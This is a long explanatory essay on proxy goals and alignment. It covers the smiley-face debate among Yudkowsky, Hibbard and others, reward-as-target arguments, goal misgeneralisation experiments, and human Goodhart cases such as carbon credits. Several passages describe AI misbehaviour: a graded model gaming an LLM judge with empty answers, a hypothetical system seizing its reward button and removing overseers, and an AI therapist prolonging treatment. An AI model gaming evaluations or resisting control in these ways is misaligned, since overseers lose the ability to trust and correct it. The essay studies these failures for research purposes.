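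Yudkowsky's criticism is fair about how Hibbard's plan works but less fair about what Hibbard wanted machines to value. Hibbard proposed training a recogniser on simple machines, then using it, unchanged, as the source of a far more powerful machine's motives. Yudkowsky identified a real weakness in this: a weak machine never makes a molecular face, so nobody gets the chance to label one as a mistake. But Hibbard wanted machines to recognise happiness, and from voices and body language as well as faces. Since a molecular cartoon has no voice or body, a machine built to his plan might more plausibly make dolls that looked, sounded and moved like happy people.

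Hibbard had also changed the plan by 2004, so that machines would keep updating their ability to recognise people and their happiness. He told Yudkowsky that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 version. Yudkowsky promised to add a footnote about the change but still criticised the old passage, because he thought both versions had the same flaw.

*Magical Categories* adds that even a perfect concept of a smile would not help, since a powerful machine would wire people's faces into permanent smiles. This argument works against a machine that values smiles, but Yudkowsky would need a different example for Hibbard's machine, such as Bostrom's electrodes in the pleasure centres.

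### Loosemore's charge of inconsistency

Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College in New York State, turned Hibbard's complaint into a general argument. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) considers a machine whose makers told it to maximise human pleasure, and which puts everyone on an intravenous drip. Loosemore writes that if a person seriously proposed this as the best way to make humanity happy, most of us would question that person's sanity. He finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent for reaching the same conclusion.

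Loosemore argues that the example depends on a hidden assumption, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine that follows the doctrine cannot consider that the reasoning behind its conclusions may be wrong. But a superintelligent machine would know that its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its estimates contain errors and it has to cut its searches short. The example works only if the machine replies "I don't care" when its programmers tell it that the drip is the result of a design error. Loosemore thinks no coherent intelligence could know that it is fallible and still reply this way. He predicts that even a badly designed machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

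Loosemore also discusses a safeguard that Yudkowsky had considered in 2011, extra code that compares the machine's goal with what the programmers intended. Yudkowsky worried that the machine might satisfy this code most fully by rewiring the programmers' brains until they approved. Loosemore asks why the machine would rewire them before asking them, if it is supposed to ask first. Both could be right, because they have different safeguards in mind. Loosemore assumes a rule that the machine must ask before acting, which forbids rewiring anyone before it has asked, whereas Yudkowsky is worried about a goal of maximising the programmers' satisfaction, which doesn't include that rule.

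Loosemore's last argument is that the frightening examples all assume a machine that reasons in explicit logical statements and maximises a single number. Human minds seem to work by balancing many weak constraints at once, so no single badly worded goal can determine what they do. In 2014 he counted about seven billion working minds of this kind and no general intelligence of the logical kind. Today's language models have more in common with his preferred design, since they store information across billions of numbers rather than in separate statements. That makes an absurdly literal machine less likely, but a machine could still understand what people want and ignore it, as many humans do.

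### Knowing what was meant and acting on it

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the best-known reply in the title of a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. As in Bostrom's electrodes example, the machine would know what its makers wanted but still pursue the goal in its code. MIRI's research agenda compares this with evolution. People can learn that natural selection favoured sex because it leads to children, but they still use contraception.

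Bensinger also considers the remedy of telling the machine to adopt better values once it is clever enough to understand them. Somebody has to write that instruction as code before the machine can understand it. The code must contain some test for "better values", and if that test is slightly wrong, the machine will follow it anyway. A machine that later discovers the mistake has no reason to correct it unless its code already gives it one.

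Hibbard, Loosemore and Bensinger are partly arguing about different questions. One is whether a machine has the concept its makers had in mind, and the other is whether that concept guides what it does. In Hibbard's own design, the answer to the first can be yes while the answer to the second is no. The design has a recogniser, which the developers fix early and which supplies the score, and a model of the world, which keeps improving. The model may come to represent human happiness in great detail while the recogniser still gives a doll the top score. The machine uses the model to plan how to raise that score. The two assumptions that Hibbard called contradictory can therefore both hold, each of a different part of the machine. The household robot that holds a magazine cover up to its camera could likewise know that the cover is not a child.

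Loosemore's argument has the same problem. A machine that allows for its own mistakes has a reason to check whether the drip really produces pleasure as its goal defines it. But it has a reason to treat the programmers' protest as evidence of a mistake only if its goal refers in some way to what they meant. Otherwise, the machine could answer "I don't care" without contradicting itself, though that would be a terrible answer.

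The objection has some merit as a claim about engineering, though. Bensinger assumes that programmers write the goal by hand before the machine understands anything. If developers could get a machine to understand people while it was still too weak to resist correction, they might be able to use that understanding to shape its goal. By the early 2020s this had become possible in practice.

### What language models changed

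Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, used faces to question the fragility of value in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). A face without a nose is badly wrong, and nobody can write down in code what makes a face look right. Yet networks trained on photographs were already producing faces with every feature in place, which most people took for real. Grace suggested that machines might learn human values about as well, and that the small remaining errors might not matter much.

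Language models support her point about learning. *Magical Categories* discusses Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose family went to court over whether doctors should withdraw the feeding tube that kept her alive. Yudkowsky argues that photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece could never teach a machine whether withdrawing the tube was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece had to think about life support. A language model learns from much richer data, including what people wrote about Schiavo, and can set out the arguments on each side. If asked whether a person who wants peace would be content with universal solitary confinement, it will answer no.

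Later work has weakened another of Yudkowsky's comparisons. He mocked the idea that a network could learn to play chess from examples of winning and losing sequences of moves. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network on positions from 10 million games, using a conventional chess program's evaluations as labels. The network reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, in fast online games against people, without looking ahead. Its training data were more informative than a simple record of wins and losses, but it learned from labelled examples, as Yudkowsky's imaginary network did.

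Matthew Barnett (2023) asked in a LessWrong post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, whether models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, should make MIRI more optimistic. GPT-4 generally did what users intended rather than what they literally wrote, and it gave sensible answers to ethical questions. Barnett's argument was about what MIRI called value identification, the problem of producing an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. A machine that understood values but kept quiet or lied about them would not help with this. GPT-4 gave its judgements openly, so developers could soon ask a model how good an outcome was and use the answer as the function. Barnett thought this nearly solved a problem that MIRI had presented as hard, if the standard was the judgement of an ordinary person. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about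 human values, or accuse MIRI of having predicted that AI would fail to understand people.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the difficulty was always getting human values into a machine's preferences, and that their complexity makes this harder because there is more to get in. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of the mechanism but don't solve the main problem. He added that MIRI had not foreseen GPT-4 and so had not worded its older explanations to guard against this misunderstanding.

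The dispute is partly about who said what, and the older texts are available.

| Year | Writer | Statement | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Hibbard | A superintelligence "will certainly not be fooled" by smiley faces | Having the concept |
| 2006 | Yudkowsky | It is wrong that "any sufficiently intelligent mind will automatically *classify*" as people wish | Having the concept |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky | "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication" | Conveying the concept in training |
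| 2013 | Bensinger | Flawed code still guides a machine "smart enough to fully understand our values" | Acting on the concept |
| 2016 | Soares | "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task" | Getting the concept out in usable form |
| 2017 | MIRI's agenda | Developers must build a system "to pursue" the intended goals as well as understand them | Acting on the concept |

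These statements support MIRI's claim that it did not expect superintelligent machines to misunderstand people. Bensinger says so directly, and Yudkowsky's 2006 remark is about how a mind sorts things, not what it can work out. The statements from 2008 and 2016 also support Barnett, because they treat conveying or extracting human values as a serious difficulty in its own right, and this now looks easier than MIRI suggested. In Yudkowsky's and Bensinger's accounts, a machine is already too powerful to correct by the time it gains full understanding, but language models acquired much of that understanding while developers could still retrain them or switch them off.

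Other participants under Barnett's post questioned how much this helps. One, siding with MIRI, pointed out that it is also easy to write a program that telephones a stranger and asks what is good, which nobody thinks solves the problem. Others fairly replied that a stranger is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the machine that makes it. Another participant argued that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the bad ones, so what matters is whether the intended goal has become easier to specify relative to the rest. A third asked how MIRI could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not share them. Nobody had a good answer to that in 2023. Researchers have since caught models doing things that the same models describe as unwanted when asked. In those cases at least, the models had the concept,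 but it did not determine what they did.

### Why a good judge can have absurd favourites

Barnett's proposal also depends on whether a function that matches people's judgments of ordinary outcomes will also match their judgments of the outcomes it rates highest. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune tested something similar for images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015). They took a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories about as well as any network of its day. They then ran a search that randomly changed images and kept the changes that raised the network's confidence in a chosen category. The search found images that looked like abstract patterns to people but that the network placed in the chosen category, often with more than 99% confidence. For example, it classified a pattern of yellow and black stripes as a school bus and wavy lines as a king penguin.

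The network had learned to tell school buses from 999 other things, and yellow and black stripes are an excellent clue for that. Its training didn't require it to detect a bus as well. Ordinary accuracy gives little protection against a search for the highest score. A network that misclassified only one in a million of the possible black-and-white images would still get about 2⁶⁵⁵¹⁶ of them wrong, since a million is about 2²⁰. Picking images at random would hardly ever turn up one of these errors, but the search can select one if the network scores it above every real smile.

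This limits what we can conclude from Grace's faces. A network that generates faces is trained to produce typical ones, like those in its training data. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the image with the highest score, which may be nothing like a typical example. Yudkowsky's edge instantiation is the same worry about outcomes in the world. A machine that used its knowledge of human values to produce a typical good outcome would be much safer than one that searched for the outcome with the highest rating.

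Nguyen and colleagues also tried to repair their networks by adding the fooling images to the training data as a separate category. This helped a lot with the network that classified photographs. When they repeated the search after retraining, its median confidence in the new fooling images was about 12%, compared with 88% before. Retraining hardly helped a simpler network that classified handwritten digits. Even after many rounds, the search kept producing new images that this network classified as digits with near certainty.

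Later work weakened the result further. Researchers developed adversarial training, in which they search for small changes to each image that would mislead the network, then train it to classify the altered images correctly. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues searched for images that raised such a network's score for a category, and got recognisable dogs, birds and landscapes. So it is not inevitable that a learned concept gives its highest scores to absurd images, and better training can bring the images a network scores highest much closer to those people would choose. Adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of change used in training, and it usually makes the network somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

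Language models that act as judges have a similar weakness. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues describe a training run in which one model graded another's answers. The graded model stopped solving the problems and wrote only opening phrases such as "let's solve this step by step", and the judge marked many of them correct. Several leading models made the same mistake as judges, and some accepted a single colon as a correct answer. Any of these judges could have explained why a colon does not solve an equation. Zhao and colleagues trained a new judge on thousands of empty answers marked as wrong, and it rejected nearly all the tricks they had found.

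## The reply that training on a measure does not make the measure the goal

Bostrom stipulates that his machine has the final goal of making people smile. Alex Turner, an AI researcher whose doctorate was on reinforcement learning, argued in 2022 that rewarding a machine for smiles would probably not give it that goal. In his view, reward shapes a trained system's habits, and those habits may concern anything that was happening when the reward arrived. He thinks such systems do not, in general, try to get the reward itself.

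### What reward does during training

Turner had in mind policy-gradient methods, a family of training algorithms that developers often use for RLHF. After an action, the simplest of these algorithms changes the network's numbers by

Δθ = α(r − b) ∇log π(a|s)

Here θ is the numbers inside the network, α is a small step size, r is the reward and b is the average reward so far. The last term is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely in situation s. The reward appears only as a multiplier, which sets the size of the change and whether the action becomes more or less likely. The network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input, and what changes inside it depends on the computations that produced the action.

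Turner gives the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led the person to eat the pizza, such as that the shop is nearby or that the evening will be fun. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them. And if the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training selects for going to red objects as strongly as it selects for high reward, so this selection doesn't show that the system pursues reward.

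Turner (2022), in *Seriously, what goes wrong with "reward the agent when it makes you smile"?*, applied this to the smile example. A person watches an AI agent through a webcam that the agent doesn't know about at first, and presses a reward button whenever it makes her smile. Training continues until the agent is generally intelligent. Turner doubted both usual predictions: that the agent would kill her and press the button for ever, and that it would paralyse her face into a smile. The second prediction assumes that training would give the agent a single dominant goal that happens to match how people describe the situation.

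Turner thought the agent would more likely acquire many habits triggered by particular situations, such as telling a joke when someone is near. He was 80% confident that it is very hard to train an agent that, on reflection, would maximise only familiar quantities such as the number of happy people. A trained agent would probably also care about odd ones, such as how often it has to look at a cube in a blue room. He still expected something to go wrong, but he did not know what.

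### What a robot could learn from smiles

Suppose the household robot trains in the evenings, when the family sits under a yellow lamp in the living room. Before it tells a joke, its network predicts whether the listener will be happy (x₁), whether she will smile (x₂) and whether people will be under the lamp (x₃). Each x is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The probability that the robot tells the joke is

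p = 1/(1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃))

The weights w start at zero, so p starts at 50%. For this small network, the training rule becomes

Δwᵢ = α(r − b)(1 − p)xᵢ

If the joke earns a reward of 1, the average so far is 0.5 and α is 0.1, then every weight whose x is 1 rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. On an ordinary evening all three weights rise equally, although the camera recorded only the smile. After a thousand such evenings the robot tells jokes reliably, but its behaviour doesn't show which of the three results is its goal.

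The weights separate only when a joke produces some of the results without the others. If a guest smiles politely at a bad joke, the weights for smiling and the lamp rise, but the weight for happiness does not. If a child enjoys a joke with a straight face, the robot gets no reward, and the weights for happiness and the lamp fall. A joke that works in the garden raises the weights for happiness and smiling but not for the lamp.

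| What the robot comes to pursue | Training that favours this | What it might do with far greater powers |
|---|---|---|
| People's happiness | Smiles and happiness nearly always coincide, and the network already has a good concept of happiness | Roughly what the family wanted |
| Smiles | Polite smiles and straight-faced enjoyment are common | Use electrodes |
| People under the lamp | Nearly every joke takes place in one room, and the lamp is easy to detect | Keep the family in the living room |

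More varied training would remove the robot's interest in the lamp. But it would also teach the robot to tell smiles from happiness and to prefer smiles, because smiles earn the reward. The robot ends up caring about happiness only if smiles and happiness usually occur together in training, or if something besides the reward favours happiness, such as what the network learned beforehand. The choice of measure therefore still matters despite Turner's argument, because the more thoroughly training teaches the robot what earns reward, the more the robot resembles Bostrom's machine.

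### Goals stranger than the measure

A robot that gathers people under a lamp is no safer than one that collects smiles. Yudkowsky agrees with Turner that training on a measure does not make the measure the goal, but he draws a gloomier conclusion. In remarks that a participant reposted under Turner's post about smiles, he describes developers who train an AI for something sensible, such as obeying orders safely. The AI ends up with a goal nobody chose, and the most efficient way to satisfy it is a tiny molecular structure shaped roughly like a paper clip. He calls the popular version, in which the AI runs a paper clip factory, "a distortion of the original example". Turner replied that he found the molecular outcome very improbable.

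The older texts only partly support Yudkowsky's account. The molecular smiley faces in *Magical Categories* illustrate a wrongly learned goal, but they still resemble the measure, and the essay's other example, the wired faces, involves no mistake in learning. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a factory AI whose designers give it the goal of making paper clips, so readers who understood the paper clip example that way were following a well-known published version.

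Another participant, who had often used such scenarios, said they were meant to describe outcomes that nobody knew how to rule out, not to predict what would happen. Something equally bad but harder to foresee might happen instead, the participant said. That is a reasonable use of the examples, but it gives no estimate of how likely a disaster is.

How dangerous a strange goal would be depends partly on whether the system has a few goals or a large collection of habits. One of Turner's critics argued that training favours compact solutions. A solution that uses fewer of the network's parameters leaves more ways to set the rest, so training is more likely to find it. He said that a general problem-solver with a few simple goals takes up less room than thousands of separate habits, and that those goals would have to track the reward almost perfectly during training. Turner answered that constantly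 searching for the best plan wastes time, and that people, the only general intelligences available for study, don't search that way before every decision. One participant at first found the compactness argument intuitive but later rejected it, because networks don't necessarily favour the solutions with the shortest descriptions. The critic then clarified that he meant a general ability to solve problems, whatever the goal. Turner thought this was close to his own view, though they had not settled what goals the ability would serve.

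### Coins, mazes and learned goals

Researchers have deliberately produced wrongly learned goals in small video games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Unlike the system in Bostrom's example, which disappoints its designers by scoring well on a wrong objective, an agent with a wrongly learned goal can score badly on a correct one.

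Their main experiment used CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts on the left and is rewarded only for reaching a coin, while avoiding enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. For the test, Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It did this much less often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

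In another version, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, although the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The part that chose actions and the part that estimated reward had learned different stand-ins for the coin, so the agent may not have had a single goal.

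The success rate is misleading because coins often lie on the agent's route. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, found that a standard agent collected the coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. They thought skill at avoiding hazards could explain the difference. Their own agent, which kept learning in the new levels without reward, went back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

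Modest variety in training can be enough. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, placed coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level during training, and the agent then found them anywhere in the level. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved a result that helps explain when variety is too rare to work. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour in a fraction α of training levels. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 point in each of those levels and nothing elsewhere, so

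average loss ≤ α

If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, the resulting agent can have the wrong goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose adding a second algorithm that looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. They proved that an ideal version prevents the problem. In their experiments, existing versions did better than standard training but sometimes failed. The proof assumes that the reward is correct in the levels the algorithm finds. The household robot's reward would not be correct, because the robot earns nothing when a child enjoys a joke without smiling.

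Turner had asked how a history of rewards turns into a system's values. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* by training 108 agents in simple mazes to reach one or two objects in turn, such as a red cross, and then giving them choices between pairs of objects. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a simple ranking of the objects correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. The agents had fairly consistent preferences, although training did not require this. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived a second stage that rewarded a different object.

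Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature an agent follows seems to depend on details of the network and the task. Brown and Young could predict an agent's preferences well from its training history, but only in mazes with a handful of shapes and colours.

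### When a means becomes an end

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to open chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, although half were useless. The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only by opening chests, but the agent had learned to pursue the keys it needed to open them.

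The same confusion can enter the reward itself when a system learns its reward from people's choices, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025; AAAI 2026). Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. Common methods treat the choice as evidence of immediate reward, so they can assign reward to eating vegetables even when the person chose them only for their health.

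Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show that a small error of this kind can be ruinous. The numbers here are illustrative. An agent spends an average of 100 steps in an ordinary state, worth 0 a step, before it reaches a preparatory state worth −1. The next step takes it to the goal, worth 20, and then it starts again. A full cycle averages 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 a step. Suppose the learned reward gives the preparatory state +1 instead of −1, because people choose it on the way to the goal.

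| Behaviour | Learned reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the cycle | 21/102 ≈ 0.21 | 19/102 ≈ 0.19 |
| Stay in the preparatory state | 1 | −1 |

The agent stays in the preparatory state forever, which is the worst possible outcome under the true reward. This can happen when the agent can't return to the goal often and can easily remain in a state that is useful only as preparation. Marklund and colleagues point to the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder towards a key and then stayed on the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist that keeps setting a patient short exercises, because a cured patient would leave and bring it no more reward.

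Their theorems about severe failure cover only the three-state example, and they admit that their definition of the error is probably too strict for real systems. The example still limits what we can conclude from Turner's argument. Even a system that faithfully pursued what its designers rewarded could do great harm if the wrong step were credited with the reward. If the person at the webcam smiled as soon as a joke began, the agent might learn to start jokes and never finish them.

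### Systems that pursue the score itself

Some critics think Turner was wrong about reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question on LessWrong, cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that many training algorithms produce systems that aim at reward. The clearest candidates are systems that plan, such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. It looks ahead for moves likely to win, and winning earned it reward in training. Turner had confined his argument mainly to algorithms that learn which actions work without planning ahead. He suspected that whether a system aims at reward depends on how much of its computation goes into search when it acts. Even AlphaZero would not plan to tamper with its score, though, because its model of the world contains only the board.

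A planner that knew about its own reward might behave differently. *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical machine that gives a woman a cookie whenever a wispy cloud passes overhead. She would not come to want clouds, and she would stop thinking about them if she could safely take the cookies out of the machine. The analogy holds only if the system already values reward as she values cookies, which Turner disputes. It fits a system that chooses plans by predicting their reward better than it fits one whose reward only adjusts its habits.

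Language models have made Turner less confident. In 2022 he argued that a system would acquire other goals before it knew what reward was. By 2025 he had withdrawn this argument, because language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. He had already conceded that training on many different tasks might favour thoughts about reward. Training strengthens a habit useful only for sonnets when the task is to write a sonnet, but it could strengthen an interest in the score on every task. Turner has also pointed out that knowing about reward is different from wanting it, since people know about the reward system in their own brains and mostly care about other things.

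If a system did want its reward button pressed, people could get useful work from it as long as they controlled the button. *Reward button alignment*, a post on this arrangement, calls it a terrible plan. A capable enough system would try to seize the button and get rid of anyone who might turn it off. People would fare as badly as in Bostrom's example, although the system would have no interest in smiles.

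Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce such a system unless developers encourage it. He notes that in an Anthropic experiment designed to lead a model towards rewriting its own reward code, the model almost never did so. He argues that faking a solution to pass a test does not show that a model wants reward, and that a model that writes about getting a high reward may only mean doing the task well. He would accept that he was wrong if, after standard training, a system tried to influence the reward signal itself and, across varied tasks, chose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time when it could have only one.

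## The view that proxy failure is gradual and already familiar

Turner and his critics disagree about what training instills in a machine. Economists and social scientists have studied a similar problem in people, who pursued imperfect measures long before machines did. Many have concluded that such measures often fail, but only partly, and that someone usually notices in time to change them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a similar view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the clips, and people would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust a system with important tasks only after it has behaved well on less important ones.

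### Money, crime figures and insurance claims

Goodhart's law came out of a change in British monetary policy in 1971. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) calls the change "troublesome and at times unhappy". The authorities removed limits on bank lending and planned to control the amount of money through interest rates. Past data suggested this would work, because people and firms had held less money when rates were high. But banks used their new freedom to bid for deposits, and at times a company could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money in another. This raised the official measure of money, although the company had no more to spend than before.

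The blog post *Goodhart's Law* (2018) reprints an account in which Goodhart says the oil shock and property crash of those years might have weakened such relationships anyway. He found it remarkable that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the quantities that authorities had chosen as targets. He meant the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" at a conference in Sydney. Britain eventually gave up monetary targets and in 1992 adopted a target for inflation itself, which was closer to what the authorities wanted.

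Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, made a broader claim in 1976, now known as Campbell's law. The more people use a number to make social decisions, he wrote, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. Unlike Goodhart, he also worried about damage to schools and police forces themselves. He believed President Nixon's campaign against crime had mainly led police to leave crimes unrecorded or record them as less serious. In Texarkana, a company paid according to test results had taught pupils the answers to test questions. Campbell still wanted governments to measure the effects of their policies, and he thought tests were useful as long as teachers aimed at general competence.

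Kerr (1975), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, collected similar cases from management. An insurance company judged how accurately its staff paid claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complain when underpaid but seldom when overpaid, so the staff learned to pay doubtful claims. Kerr put much of the blame on managers' fondness for simple, objective numbers.

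Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve conflicting goals, and that rewarding one while hoping for another can be sensible. For example, a police department may also need its officers to do a kind of social work. But this only makes sense if the officers will do some of that work without a reward.

### A bonus for one task out of two

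Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built an economic model of this problem. A worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. A bonus for a measured task makes the worker try harder but draws effort away from the others. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores.

Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary is happy to work eight hours a day. She spends four hours on basic skills, which an exam tests, and four on reasoning and curiosity, which it does not. The school then offers a bonus for each hour of tested teaching, and can calculate those hours exactly from the exam results. For every £15 added to the hourly bonus, she teaches two more tested hours and one fewer untested hour. The extra work also strains her, and the table shows this strain in pounds. A tested hour is worth £30 to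 the school. The last two columns show the total value of the teaching, minus the strain, for two possible values of an untested hour.

| Bonus per tested hour | Tested hours | Untested hours | Strain | Net value if an untested hour is worth £30 | Net value if it is worth £60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | £0 | £240 | £360 |
| £15 | 6 | 3 | £15 | £255 | £345 |
| £30 | 8 | 2 | £60 | £240 | £300 |
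| £45 | 10 | 1 | £135 | £195 | £225 |

The bonus payments cancel out, because the teacher gains what the school loses. With a perfect measure of the tested task, the best bonus is

b = v₁ − kv₂

where v₁ is the value of another tested hour, v₂ is the value of another untested hour, and k is the number of untested hours lost for each tested hour gained. Here k is ½. If both kinds of hour are worth £30, the best bonus is £15. If an untested hour is worth £60, the best bonus is zero, and above that the school would do better to penalise tested teaching. Errors in the exam make a bonus less attractive still, since they expose the teacher's pay to luck.

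Tested hours rise throughout the table, while the net value eventually falls. The decline is gradual because the teacher gives up untested work a little at a time. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a worker who does not mind how the hours are divided. Even a tiny bonus then moves all the worker's effort to the measured task, which makes the job worthless if it also depends on the other task. They use this case to explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, since a bonus for speed might destroy attention to detail, which the homeowner cannot measure.

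A fixed wage does better in the model only because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point. Up to that point, workers will divide their hours among tasks as the employer prefers. Employers can also check the quality of work they pay for by the piece, or give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another.

### Credits for destroying a greenhouse gas

Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant, also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as waste. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a factory could earn credits for destroying HFC-23. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent, and a country that bought it could emit one more tonne. This measure left out why the gas was produced, so a factory could earn credits even if it had produced extra gas in order to destroy it.

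The payments were large. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) puts the warming effect of HFC-23 at 12,000 times that of carbon dioxide, so destroying one tonne would earn 12,000 credits. At €10 each, those credits would be worth €120,000. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, destruction cost less than €1 per credit at factories in developing countries, so destroying the same tonne would cost less than €12,000.

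*Has JI Reduced GHG Emissions?* (Stockholm Environment Institute, 2015), drawing on a study by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss, describes four Russian plants that produced the potent greenhouse gases HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆). Two of the three projects at these plants began with safeguards against earning credits for extra waste. In June 2011 the projects dropped them and backdated the change to the start of 2010. Waste production jumped in that same quarter to levels the plants had never reached before. Most of the increase came from producing more waste per tonne of product, not from making more product.

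The third project never had safeguards, and its waste SF₆ rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9%, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the four plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66–79% of those issued to them while no safeguards applied. The plants burned the extra gas, so the gas itself did not warm the planet. Yeo explains that the harm came from the buyers, who could use the credits instead of cutting their own emissions.

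In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*, Kollmuss says researchers cannot prove fraud, and a Russian expert rejects the findings. The timing is still strong evidence that the plants responded to the credits. Schneider's earlier study, *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found a similar pattern in the parallel scheme for developing countries, where factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not earn credits. That scheme's total effect is less clear. Carbon Pulse reports on another study, which found that some projects received too many credits and others too few, and that these errors may have cancelled out.

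Regulators acted, but slowly. SEI cites a 2005 United Nations paper which said that credits could be worth more than it cost to make the refrigerant. In June 2011, the same month the Russian projects dropped their safeguards, the European Union adopted a ban on HFC-23 credits that would begin in 2013. That November, the scheme for developing countries cut the amount of waste eligible for credits from 3% of refrigerant output to 1%, according to EIA, an environmental campaign group. The damage was limited and people corrected the rules, as the gradual view would predict, but the correction took about six years. The failure itself was abrupt, since the Russian plants changed their behaviour within a few months.

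Later measurements make the correction look less complete. Between 1995 and 2014, HFC-23 emissions calculated from air measurements agreed well with those expected from countries' reports, according to Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*. A gap then opened, and in 2023 the world emitted about 14,200 tonnes, at least 11,400 more than the reports implied. Regulators who relied on reports alone would have thought the problem nearly solved. Nobody has established why the gap opened, and it is not evidence that anyone gamed the credits.

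### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies often rank posts by how likely a user is to reply to them, share them or linger over them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives users what they say they want. The researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023 and published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order.

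The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they made readers feel worse about that side, by 0.17. Readers reported feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions.

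Overall, users wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted to see its political tweets less (by 0.18). So engagement was a slightly useful proxy in general but a bad one for politics. This lends some support to Russell's concern about recommendation systems, but the study compared small samples of tweets and did not test whether years of such ranking change people's views.

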